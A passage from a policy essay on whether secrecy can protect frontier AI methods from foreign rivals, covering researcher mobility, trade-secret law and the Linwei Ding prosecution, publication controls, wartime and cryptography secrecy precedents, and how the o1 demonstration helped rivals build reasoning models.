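Imperfect secrecy is harder to justify. If a fifth of the gain still leaks after a 10 per cent slowdown, the leader keeps 24 units, so secrecy helps only if more than 40 per cent would have leaked without it. Secrecy is easier to justify against a weaker rival. If the rival produces only 20 units on its own, the leader could slow down by 40 per cent and still benefit from secrecy, provided more than half of its gain would otherwise leak. Aschenbrenner believed in 2024 that American research was far ahead of everyone else's, so his argument is closer to this second case.

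Lohn's half-year gap doesn't show which case is more realistic, because it already reflects whatever China obtains from the United States.

The word "instantly" also matters, because if every method leaked after six months, the leader could work at full speed and still be six months ahead in methods. Whether that is enough depends on what the lead is for, but it is less than the one or two years Aschenbrenner wanted.

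Nobody has published a reliable measurement of how many algorithmic insights leak. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said his own guess was that China was downloading all the research and code of American AI labs every night. The known cases, such as the 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messages and the Claude Code leak, exposed much less.

The size of the slowdown is equally uncertain, and Aschenbrenner's 10 per cent was an illustration. A 10 per cent slowdown seems reasonable for RAND's levels 2 and 3, which mostly add controls that security-conscious companies already use. But the measures he proposed mostly belong to levels 4 and 5, where 10 per cent looks too low. His argument could still be right if the labs are leaking nearly everything to a rival that would otherwise be far behind.

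A company can reduce the burden of secrecy by applying the strictest rules to only a few insights. These rules best suit a training trick that outsiders can't see and only a handful of people know, because only those people would have to work in isolation. Protecting a method as widely used as attention would mean isolating most of the research staff. The company would need to choose what to protect early, often before it knew how valuable a method was, because it can't make employees forget what they have already learned.

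## Researchers who change employers

When a researcher resigns from a frontier lab, her next employer benefits from what she learned there. Some of that knowledge is specific secrets, such as the proportions in a data mix or a setting that keeps a large training run stable. American courts can forbid her to use these secrets, even if she memorised them and took no files. The rest is judgement about which ideas to test, which early results to distrust, and when a training run is about to fail. The law treats this judgement as part of her general skill and experience, which she may use anywhere.

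Knowledge of failures falls between the two. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which nearly every state has adopted in some form, extends protection to costly research showing that a process does not work. But suppose her new lab has ten plausible fixes for a problem, and only one works. Testing them in random order takes 5.5 attempts on average. If she knows from her old job that five of them do not work, the average falls to three. If each attempt takes two weeks of computing time, she saves the lab five weeks on average. She only has to suggest starting with the other five. Her old employer would struggle to prove that she had used a secret, because a researcher with good instincts might have given the same advice.

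### What happens to an inventor's ideas after a move

Economists can't observe trade secrets directly, so they often follow patents instead. *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), by Jasjit Singh and Ajay Agrawal, measured how often companies cited a recruit's earlier patents before and after hiring them, and compared the change with that for similar patents by other inventors. Hiring the inventor more than tripled the company's citations to those patents, an increase of about 219 per cent. The recruit's own later work accounted for almost half of the increase, and the recruit remained important to the company's use of the patents for years.

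Anyone could have read those patents, so the result suggests that even a published idea is much easier to use when its inventor works at the company. It also suggests that colleagues absorb only part of what a recruit knows. The study may overstate the effect of hiring, since companies often recruit people in fields where they already plan to work. Patents are also a poor proxy for training tricks that nobody wrote down.

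People also keep in touch with the places they leave. In *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2006), Agrawal, Iain Cockburn and John McHale estimated, again from patent citations, that about 50 per cent more knowledge flowed to an inventor's former location than if the inventor had never lived there. A researcher who moves from Beijing to San Francisco may therefore pass some knowledge back through former colleagues without changing jobs again. Most of that contact is ordinary and legal.

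### Moves between American labs

Researchers often move between the leading labs. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten AI companies.

| Company | People hired for each departure | Average yearly growth in these roles |
|---|---|---|
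| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | Not reported |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |

A company that is growing fast can have a high ratio and still lose many employees. If OpenAI grew in 2025 at its average rate, it lost roughly 20 of these employees for every 100 it had at the start of the year. The same calculation gives about seven for Anthropic. An earlier analysis by the investment firm SignalFire, which Fortune (2025) reported, also found that Anthropic kept its staff best. It had retained 80 per cent of the people it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78 per cent at DeepMind and 67 per cent at OpenAI. OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI.

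Many people who leave DeepMind take what they know to its closest competitors. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. In June, Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer and was co-leading Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, left for Anthropic within a day of Shazeer's departure.

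Meta made the most conspicuous raid on other labs in the summer of 2025, while staffing its new Superintelligence Labs. According to OODA Loop, Mark Zuckerberg often made the offers himself, to people at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple. Amodei refused to match them, saying this would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) lists 41 moves between seven labs from January 2025 to late August 2026, 24 of them to Meta. Thirteen people joined Meta in June 2025 alone, including all three members of OpenAI's Zurich office. The list covers only moves that made the news, so it greatly understates the total.

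Others leave to found companies. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had worked there for 27 years when he left in August 2026 with three well-known colleagues to start Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, had already founded the London company Ineffable Intelligence, which investors valued at $5.1 billion.

A government that wanted to keep AI methods from China could tolerate most of these moves. Shazeer's move to OpenAI was a loss for Google but not for the United States. Defence contractors also hire each other's cleared engineers, who can usually keep their clearances. But every move also gives a spy another place to look. Suppose a foreign agency has a 10 per cent chance each year of getting a particular method out of any one lab that has it. If five labs have the method and the chances are independent, the agency has a 41 per cent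 chance of getting it from at least one that year. A start-up with twenty employees and no security department would probably be an easier target than Google.

### Moves to other countries

The best data on international movement cover researchers who publish. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, from September 2026, covers more than 10,000 people with papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. It defines their origin as the country where they took their first degree. By that measure, 57 per cent came from China and 13 per cent from the United States. 41 per cent worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States, whereas in 2022 the United States had led China by 46 per cent to 27.

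For every 30 researchers of Chinese origin in the United States, only one of American origin worked in China. This ratio doesn't show how many people go back, because Chinese researchers who studied or worked in America and then went home count as Chinese-origin researchers in China. The share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in China rose from 57 per cent in 2022 to 69 per cent in 2025, but many of these researchers may never have left. Carnegie attributes the rise to more jobs in China's AI industry and to American visa rules that have made it harder for Chinese graduate students to come.

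Measuring returns requires following the same people over time. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, did this for 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions. Even if the other 13 had all gone to China, the United States would have lost only about two people a year to it.

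A few returns can still matter a great deal. Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher who had worked on Gemini, joined ByteDance in early 2025 to run its basic AI research. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI the same year and became Tencent's chief AI scientist. Their new employers can benefit even if neither man disclosed any secrets, because someone who has helped run a frontier programme knows how to choose projects and what a successful one requires.

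The Chinese government encourages such moves. Lohn told Congress's commission that the government had used rewards, such as its Thousand Talents recruitment programme, and coercion, such as Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to make people abroad return. It has had less success with researchers from other countries, despite a new visa for scientists and generous grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

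### Non-competes and trade-secret suits

The simplest way to stop a researcher from helping a competitor is a non-compete clause, which bars her from working for competitors for a period after she leaves. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has refused to enforce these clauses against ordinary employees since the nineteenth century, and since 2024 its law has explicitly voided them even if the employee signed in another state. British law is more permissive of non-competes, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind had used clauses of up to a year for some staff in London.

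Chinese models have tended to trail by half a year, so a one-year non-compete that people obeyed could make many training secrets stale before a rival heard them, though researchers' judgement would stay useful for longer. The evidence on how well non-competes hold people back is less encouraging. Michigan began to allow them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old statute. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) compared inventors there with inventors in states that continued to ban the clauses, and found that the change reduced job moves by about 8 per cent. The effect was larger for people with narrow specialities, as many AI researchers have. Later work by Marx, Singh and Fleming found that the clauses also drove inventors out of Michigan to states that didn't enforce them, and that more productive inventors were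 more likely to leave.

California employers therefore rely on trade-secret law. The federal statute lets a company sue someone who takes or misuses its secrets, but a court may not keep a person out of a job merely because of what she knows. The court needs evidence that she threatens to misuse that knowledge. Downloaded files provide such evidence, but the fact that she remembers the information usually doesn't.

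In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential files about its Grok models shortly after he had accepted a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging a campaign to get its secrets by hiring its staff. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI had described what its former employees did but had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI induced them to steal anything, or that they had used stolen secrets in their new jobs. A company will struggle to win a lawsuit against a rival that hires its researchers but doesn't ask them for its secrets, however much they know.

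### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

There has been one prominent criminal case about AI, against Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. Google employed him until the end of 2023, but by early that year he was also acting as chief executive of his own AI company in China. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reported that he told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's system.

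In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intention to benefit a foreign government. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

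The theft counts stood, and each carried up to ten years in prison, but on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company and on four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, an investor in Chinese start-ups (China Money Network, 2026, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*).

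Ding's case is a weak deterrent. He copied documents, which is the easiest kind of theft to prove. Prosecutors would not have had that evidence if he had gone home with only what he remembered. More than four years passed between the first uploads and the sentence. Junior engineers at the leading labs earn several hundred thousand dollars a year, and senior researchers can earn far more, so the fine was trivial. The prison term, the sanctions and the loss of an American career are more serious, but mainly for someone who wants to stay in America.

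### What a classified programme would add

Classification would replace the employer's contract with a duty to the government. People who receive a clearance sign a nondisclosure agreement that binds them for life, and a deliberate disclosure can be a crime whether or not a foreign government benefits. Prosecutors would then avoid the question of intent on which the espionage counts against Ding failed, but they would still have to meet the other requirements of the secrecy laws.

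Vetting starts earlier, when investigators examine an applicant's debts, foreign relatives and business ties. A clearance holder also has to report foreign travel and many foreign contacts. The top security levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out would also restrict travel and communication. Ding ran a company in China while working for Google, which a system like this is designed to detect. He could have lied on the forms, but that would have been a further offence and easier to prove.

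These measures could keep more of researchers' judgement in the country by making foreign jobs harder to take, though anyone who left would still take their judgement with them. The Commerce Department has done something similar for chips. Since October 2022, it has required American citizens and permanent residents, wherever they live, to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China, and some engineers left Chinese companies as a result. A comparable rule for frontier AI would cover researchers who hold American passports or green cards, but it would have much less force against a Chinese citizen who gives up a green card and returns to China for good.

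Classification would also restrict domestic job changes that a government might otherwise tolerate. A founder who wanted to continue classified work with former colleagues at a new company would first need approved premises and a government sponsor, which would favour the labs that already have them.

### How many researchers the rules would exclude

Ordinarily, only American citizens can hold a clearance. In rare cases, non-citizens can get limited access to particular information. How much that rule hinders the work depends on how many of the people doing it are foreign.

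Nobody publishes the citizenship of frontier researchers, so place of first degree is a rough substitute. Researchers from China made up 27 per cent of the top AI researchers working in the United States in 2019, according to ITIF (2025), and 38 per cent in 2022, according to WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*. Carnegie found a further rise of four points by 2025, which makes about 42 per cent. Carnegie's other figures imply that Americans by origin filled about 34 per cent of the places at American institutions, since they were 13 per cent of the sample and 89 per cent of them worked at home. Roughly two-thirds of the researchers at American institutions therefore took their first degree abroad.

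Many of them have since become citizens. The table shows how the loss changes with the share who could get a clearance, assuming everyone with an American first degree could get one.

| Foreign-trained researchers who could get a clearance | Share of all researchers excluded |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| A quarter | 50% |
| Half | 33% |
| Three-quarters | 17% |

A loss of a sixth to a half seems plausible. Naturalised citizens can hold clearances, but having parents or property in China could delay or block an application. Some people with American first degrees are foreign citizens.

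People who publish conference papers also differ from the staff of frontier labs, and the few figures about those labs vary. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post article, says that half the initial members of Meta's superintelligence group came from China, according to a leaked list. It also cites an analysis by The Economist in which 15 per cent of the contributors to GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. An exclusion rule might therefore harm some labs far more than others.

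New recruits would be harder to replace. Non-citizens earn nearly half of the AI-related doctorates awarded by American universities, according to the Biden White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025). A strict citizenship rule would bar all of those graduates until they naturalised, which usually takes years.

In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger found that the arrival of Jewish chemists who fled Nazi Germany raised American patenting in the chemists' research fields by 31 per cent, compared with the fields of other German chemists. Much of the increase came from Americans who entered the émigrés' fields afterwards. A country that excludes a foreign researcher could likewise lose more than that person's own work.

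Excluded researchers would also take their knowledge elsewhere. The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the American government withdrew his clearance over suspected communist ties, and after five years under restrictions he left for China, where he led the missile programme. AI researchers who lost access to their own projects would have offers from ByteDance, Tencent and Mistral in Paris. They would bring their judgement to a new employer. They could not lawfully reveal classified information they had learned, but that restriction might not cover research done before the classified programme began.

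The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic raised this problem on a small scale, and the department exempted the company's foreign staff after two weeks. Lohn recommends more visas and a friendlier climate for foreign researchers instead of exclusion, because the United States has a good record of keeping them once they arrive.

A lab could limit the citizenship rule to the few dozen people who know the most valuable details and let everyone else work outside the secret compartment. That would affect fewer people but might not reduce the damage. If a third of the lab's researchers, including a third of its top 50, could not get clearances, the lab would have to replace about 17 of those 50.

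## Published papers and open releases

Publishing a method gives it to every competitor at once, while a researcher who changes jobs takes what she knows to one new employer. If Congress granted the power, the American government could forbid its own companies to publish new methods, but it could not stop a lab in Hangzhou from publishing, and nobody can take back the papers already in circulation.

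### How American labs went quiet

The leading labs used to publish their most important methods. Google researchers described the transformer in 2017. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published scaling laws for language models, which showed that a model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the compute used in training. Each doubling of compute therefore cuts the error by about 3.4 per cent, so a company can estimate what a large training run will achieve before paying for it. In March 2022 a DeepMind team showed that most large models had been trained on too little text. Their model Chinchilla used about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but had a quarter as many weights and was trained on more than four times as much text. It did better on a wide range of tests. Anyone who read the paper could avoid training a model on too little text.

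The labs began to publish less in early 2023. In February, according to the Washington Post, Google's Jeff Dean told AI staff to share papers only after the work had gone into products. In March, OpenAI released a long technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. The same month, Anthropic said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up the field. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months.

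These policies largely support the claim in Situational Awareness that the leading labs have stopped publishing their advances. But all three companies still publish a good deal of safety research, and OpenAI released the weights of two open models in August 2025. DeepMind's embargo is also fairly short, and a paper published six months late can still save a rival some work.

A legal ban would be stricter than these policies, which any company can drop when it wants publicity or recruits. But a ban would add much less now than in 2017, when it might have prevented the publication of the transformer, because frontier labs already withhold most of what it could suppress. Its main new effect would be on universities and small companies.

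Even an uninformative paper can help a rival, because it names the people who did the work. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance emailed nearly everyone listed on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs.

### What Chinese labs publish

Some Chinese developers have published the kind of detail that American labs now withhold. In February 2024 DeepSeek described a form of reinforcement learning, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Developers had commonly trained a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how good an answer was likely to be, but GRPO doesn't need one. Instead, the model writes several answers to a problem, and a program scores them. Training then reinforces each answer by an amount A = (r − m)/s, where r is its score, m is the group's average score and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. If right answers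 score 1 and wrong ones 0, and two out of eight are right, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1, along with a report on how it had used GRPO to train the model. The report also described two approaches that had failed: scoring each step of the model's reasoning, and searching through a tree of partial solutions. DeepSeek thus published the sort of knowledge that American companies try to keep departing researchers from passing on. It did not release its training data or most of its training code.

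American labs can use these methods too, and Epoch AI notes that copying a poorer lab is easiest when its models are open. As long as American companies keep their methods secret and Chinese companies publish, the American companies benefit more from the exchange. American secrecy can therefore be worthwhile even if Chinese companies publish, but it holds back only methods that no open developer has found.

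Several Chinese companies followed DeepSeek's example. Baidu had been committed to closed models, but it released ERNIE 4.5 with open weights and cited DeepSeek as a reason. By April 2026, however, Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases. Meta also reportedly planned to keep its next generation of models closed at first and offer open versions eventually, although Mark Zuckerberg had written an essay in favour of open models in July 2024.

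In late 2026 the best open-weight models are still Chinese, and no American order could withdraw them. But the supply depends on a handful of companies, which could close much of this route themselves if they decided that openness no longer benefited them.

### The failed agreement of 1939

Physicists in different countries once tried to agree not to publish certain results. In early 1939, they had just learned that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction might follow. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted results on this question kept from Nazi Germany. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs from letters and telegrams how close he came to succeeding.

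Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, so that each author could prove who was first, but that the journals delay printing. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed to support the plan, as did a rival American group in Washington. Enrico Fermi disliked the idea but held back a paper.

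Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to withhold its results. They believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement on secrecy, and needed credit for discoveries to raise money for work on nuclear power. They had also seen a news report that wrongly suggested the Americans had already published the key result. On 22 April 1939, *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Physicists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

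Joliot's team published for ordinary scientific and financial reasons, even though Joliot had no sympathy for Germany and France was about to become Britain's wartime ally. Chinese AI companies have similar reasons to publish, since open releases bring them users, recruits and prestige, and they have much less cause than Joliot had to respect an American request for secrecy.

### Fermi's graphite measurements

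Voluntary secrecy worked better inside the United States. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee, which withheld the sensitive ones and promised to publish them later with their original dates. Fermi had already agreed, under protest, to withhold the graphite measurement that Aschenbrenner considers decisive.

A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was cheap, while heavy water was very scarce. In spring 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed few neutrons. Bothe measured much higher absorption in January 1941, and the Germans chose heavy water. Weart thought publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

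Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They went back to the German reports and recalculated both sides' measurements with modern data. The table gives absorption in millibarns, which measure how readily a material captures neutrons. A German physicist had calculated that a chain reaction was impossible above 7.8 millibarns.

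| Graphite | Wartime figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens, tested by Bothe | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| AGX, an early American grade | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Speer, American, 1942 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| AGOT, made for the first reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 |

Bothe's number was too high, but his graphite was poor. It contained more boron, a strong neutron absorber, than any American graphite in the table. Heating could not remove the boron, so a manufacturer had to start with very pure coke. The Americans found some in Pennsylvania and used the highest wartime priority to get enough graphite made from it. Siemens had lost its supply of American petroleum coke in January 1940, and German steelmakers were desperate for coke of any kind.

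Bothe had estimated 7.5 for pure carbon, whereas Fermi's secret figure was 3.0, so publishing Fermi's figure could still have provided a useful clue that Bothe's graphite was impure. But Wilhelm Hanle found boron in the graphite within a few months. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the boron and concluded that purer carbon was practically impossible to make.

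Park and colleagues make the stronger case. A Siemens manager claimed after the war that the company could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940, and an earlier warning might have led the Germans to look harder for more. But a small sample could only have shown whether graphite would work in a reactor. Building one took far more, and the Americans set out to make 250 tons for theirs. The silence may have confused the Germans for some months, but it probably didn't doom their project.

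Secrecy also had a drawback for the Allies that Aschenbrenner's version leaves out. According to Weart, the British favoured heavy water, following the French scientists who had fled to England, and Fermi's result could have redirected the British as well.

### Flerov and the missing papers

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. In 1942, while serving in the armed forces, he looked through foreign journals for new work on fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City, he found nothing from Britain, the United States or Germany from the previous two years. He concluded that physicists in those countries had stopped publishing because they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

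Flerov's inference was right about the Americans, but his letter may not have changed much. A reviewer of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, writing in The New York Review of Books, doubts that the letter would have been enough by itself. Soviet intelligence already had a copy of the Maud Report, in which British scientists told their government that a bomb was feasible. In September 1941, more than six months before Flerov wrote, a spy in London had confirmed Britain's decision to build one, according to the Carnegie Corporation (1995). Stalin's officials consulted scientists without telling them about this intelligence, and the programme that followed remained small until 1945.

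Flerov learned from the missing papers only that a project existed, not how to build a bomb, and he could notice the gap only because physicists had published freely before. The AI labs' general silence since 2023 reveals less, because a company that publishes almost nothing about training doesn't show which part of its work is going well. A new law could reveal more. If it made university papers on one method suddenly stop appearing, foreign researchers would know where to look. A censor could avoid this by delaying papers on many topics, including unimportant ones, but that would hold up far more research.

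### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

The best measurements of the harm suppression does come from American patents. In July 1940 Congress let the Patent Office order inventors to keep their applications secret. Staff from four wartime agencies reviewed applications that might matter to defence, and a recommendation from any one of them was enough for an order. An inventor who disclosed a secret invention risked two years in prison, and there was no appeal. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, puts the total at about 11,200 orders, or roughly one for every 25 applications, whereas such orders are rare today.

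Gross could identify 8,475 of these applications, excluding those from the atomic bomb project. Officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, so a direct comparison of secret patents with others would have been misleading. The government lifted nearly all the orders together in November 1945, so an invention from 1940 might have spent years in secret and one from 1945 only months. Gross used later citations to measure how much other inventors built on each patent. He compared secret patents with others of the same type and year, then checked whether the difference changed as the period of secrecy got shorter.

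Among companies without contracts from the government's wartime research office, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited later than secret patents from 1940. Patents that officials had reviewed but left public showed no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy caused the difference. The loss of citations, which Gross calls a lost generation of follow-on work, was concentrated in inventions that others filed three or four years later, and it faded as people eventually took up the hidden ideas.

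Companies also changed what they worked on. Those that received many secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, an effect that lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small companies. Some may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead, though Gross thinks large companies would then have reacted more strongly than small ones. Secret inventions were also slower to appear in products. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms and found almost none from secret patents in 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 the difference between secret and other patents was gone.

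The secrecy orders kept inventions out of print. Gross traced 1,143 words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common in other patents or in books than words from public ones. Once the orders ended, use of the words from secret patents jumped. However, this test can't detect spying, and other wartime security rules were also in force.

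Companies with research contracts showed no detectable loss of later citations. They could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, and they had a customer for the work. A classified AI programme might similarly spare its main contractors and mostly harm start-ups and universities. Wartime evidence also suggests that the length of a secrecy order matters a great deal. If a training method is useful for only a year or two, a three-year order could remain in force after the method stops being useful, and American researchers would still lose the chance to build on it.

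### Cryptography in the 1970s

Peacetime secrecy proved much harder to impose. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. They had used no classified material, but the NSA regarded the technique as classified, according to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014). In July 1977 an NSA employee, acting as a private citizen, wrote to the engineers' society that had published Hellman's papers, warning that it might be breaking arms-export law, but nobody was ever prosecuted. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but advised Hellman to present his students' papers for them at a conference that October, because the university could defend a professor more easily.

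In 1977 three researchers at MIT, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, devised the RSA system, which still protects much internet traffic. They offered their report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and they received 7,000 requests. The British signals agency GCHQ had known an equivalent method since 1973 and kept it secret until 1997, but the MIT researchers found it independently.

In 1978 the government also imposed secrecy orders on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and on a cheap voice scrambler by a group of Seattle inventors. An NSA official objected that the scrambler relied on well-known techniques and wrote that it was "too late to try to close the door" (quoted in Schneier, 2021, *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*). The agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, overruled him. After public protests, the government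 lifted both orders before the end of the year.

Inman then sought a law to restrict cryptographic research, but the NSA's history describes the proposal as "dead on arrival" in Congress. He settled for a voluntary system in which authors sent papers to the NSA for review. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports about 46 papers in the early years. The NSA objected to two and settled both cases with the authors. The system lasted about a decade and collapsed as civilian uses of cryptography multiplied.

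The National Security Agency had more success with research funding and technical standards, which it could influence without forbidding anyone to speak. It reviewed research grants, and it pressed IBM to shorten the key in a national encryption standard from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56, which left an attacker 256 times fewer keys to try than 64 would have. A government could influence AI research similarly, for example by giving academics computing time only for certain projects. But the frontier labs buy their own chips, so this would barely affect them.

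The NSA's fears turned out to be exaggerated. Inman later said foreign governments had adopted the new methods more slowly than he expected. He had also come to worry about poorly protected American companies, and said he would now ask how quickly strong encryption could reach them.

Wallerstein thought the voluntary review depended on unusual conditions. Only a few dozen people worked on cryptography, they published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject as well as they did. AI has many thousands of published researchers, many of them in China.

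## The demonstration that a capability exists

A company can keep its weights, code and papers secret and still help its rivals by showing what its model can do. The rivals learn that the result is possible, and they can often guess roughly how it was achieved.

### How a demonstration helps a rival

Suppose a project costs 1 unit and pays 5 if it succeeds. Its expected return exceeds its cost if the chance of success is above 20 per cent. A company that puts the chance at 10 per cent therefore doesn't start. When a competitor shows a working version, the company raises its estimate to 60 per cent and goes ahead, even if it has learned nothing about the method. A company that already put the chance at 30 per cent would have started anyway, though it might now spend more.

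A demonstration also narrows the search. Suppose the company has a list of ten approaches. It thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that exactly one of them works, with each equally likely to be the one, and a 50 per cent chance that none does. If it tries seven and all fail, it should put the chance that any of the remaining three works at 23 per cent, and the chance that the next one works at less than 8 per cent, so it might reasonably give up. But if a competitor's success has shown that something on the list works, the next attempt has about a 33 per cent chance. Details visible to outsiders in the product may also rule out some approaches before the company has tried any.

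In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener compared scientific discovery to codebreaking, where the most important thing to know is that the message isn't gibberish. He thought that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". The figure was a guess, and it is too high for problems where most of the work lies in building something after the idea is clear.

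### OpenAI's o1 and the models that followed

OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) described the general approach, which used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought. Results improved steadily with more of this training and with more computing time on each problem. On the AIME mathematics competition, o1 averaged 74 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o. OpenAI showed a few examples of the model's reasoning but hid the raw reasoning from customers, partly for competitive advantage. It did not disclose the training algorithm, the data or the model's size.

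Other developers followed quickly. By December, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) listed five models of the same kind, all Chinese: k0-math from Moonshot, QwQ from Alibaba, an early DeepSeek-R1, Skywork-o1 and InternThinker. DeepSeek released the full R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1 first appeared. Live Science's *Chinese researchers just built an open-source rival to ChatGPT in 2 months* (2025) described it as comparable to o1 at a fraction of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that R1 used about a tenth as much training compute as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

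The recipe turned out to be fairly simple. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek described a first version trained by rewarding only correct final answers and the right format, without human examples of reasoning. That version's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. The reasoning training for R1 cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

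Outsiders had not been able to work out this recipe from o1. Zeng and colleagues made search central to their plan for reproducing o1, in which the model would explore and compare many possible solutions, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did with moves in Go. DeepSeek tried a tree search and abandoned it, and Moonshot found that it did not need one. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* observed that attempts to replicate o1 had moved strongly away from explicit search. OpenAI's announcement had shown that reinforcement learning could produce this kind of reasoning, but rivals still had to find out which version of reinforcement learning worked.

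### Why rivals caught up with o1 so fast

Factors other than the demonstration could explain the speed. Copying accounts for some of the early imitations. In October 2024 a Shanghai team wrote in *O1 Replication Journey* that it did not expect to match o1 with so little information and money. A month later, in *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2*, the team reported success with a much easier method, which was to have o1 write out long solutions and train another model on them. It also complained that many institutions might be hiding how they got their results. DeepSeek denied having trained R1 on reasoning from OpenAI's models, and a reviewer of its paper told Scientific American that other labs' replications suggested the method worked well enough without such data.

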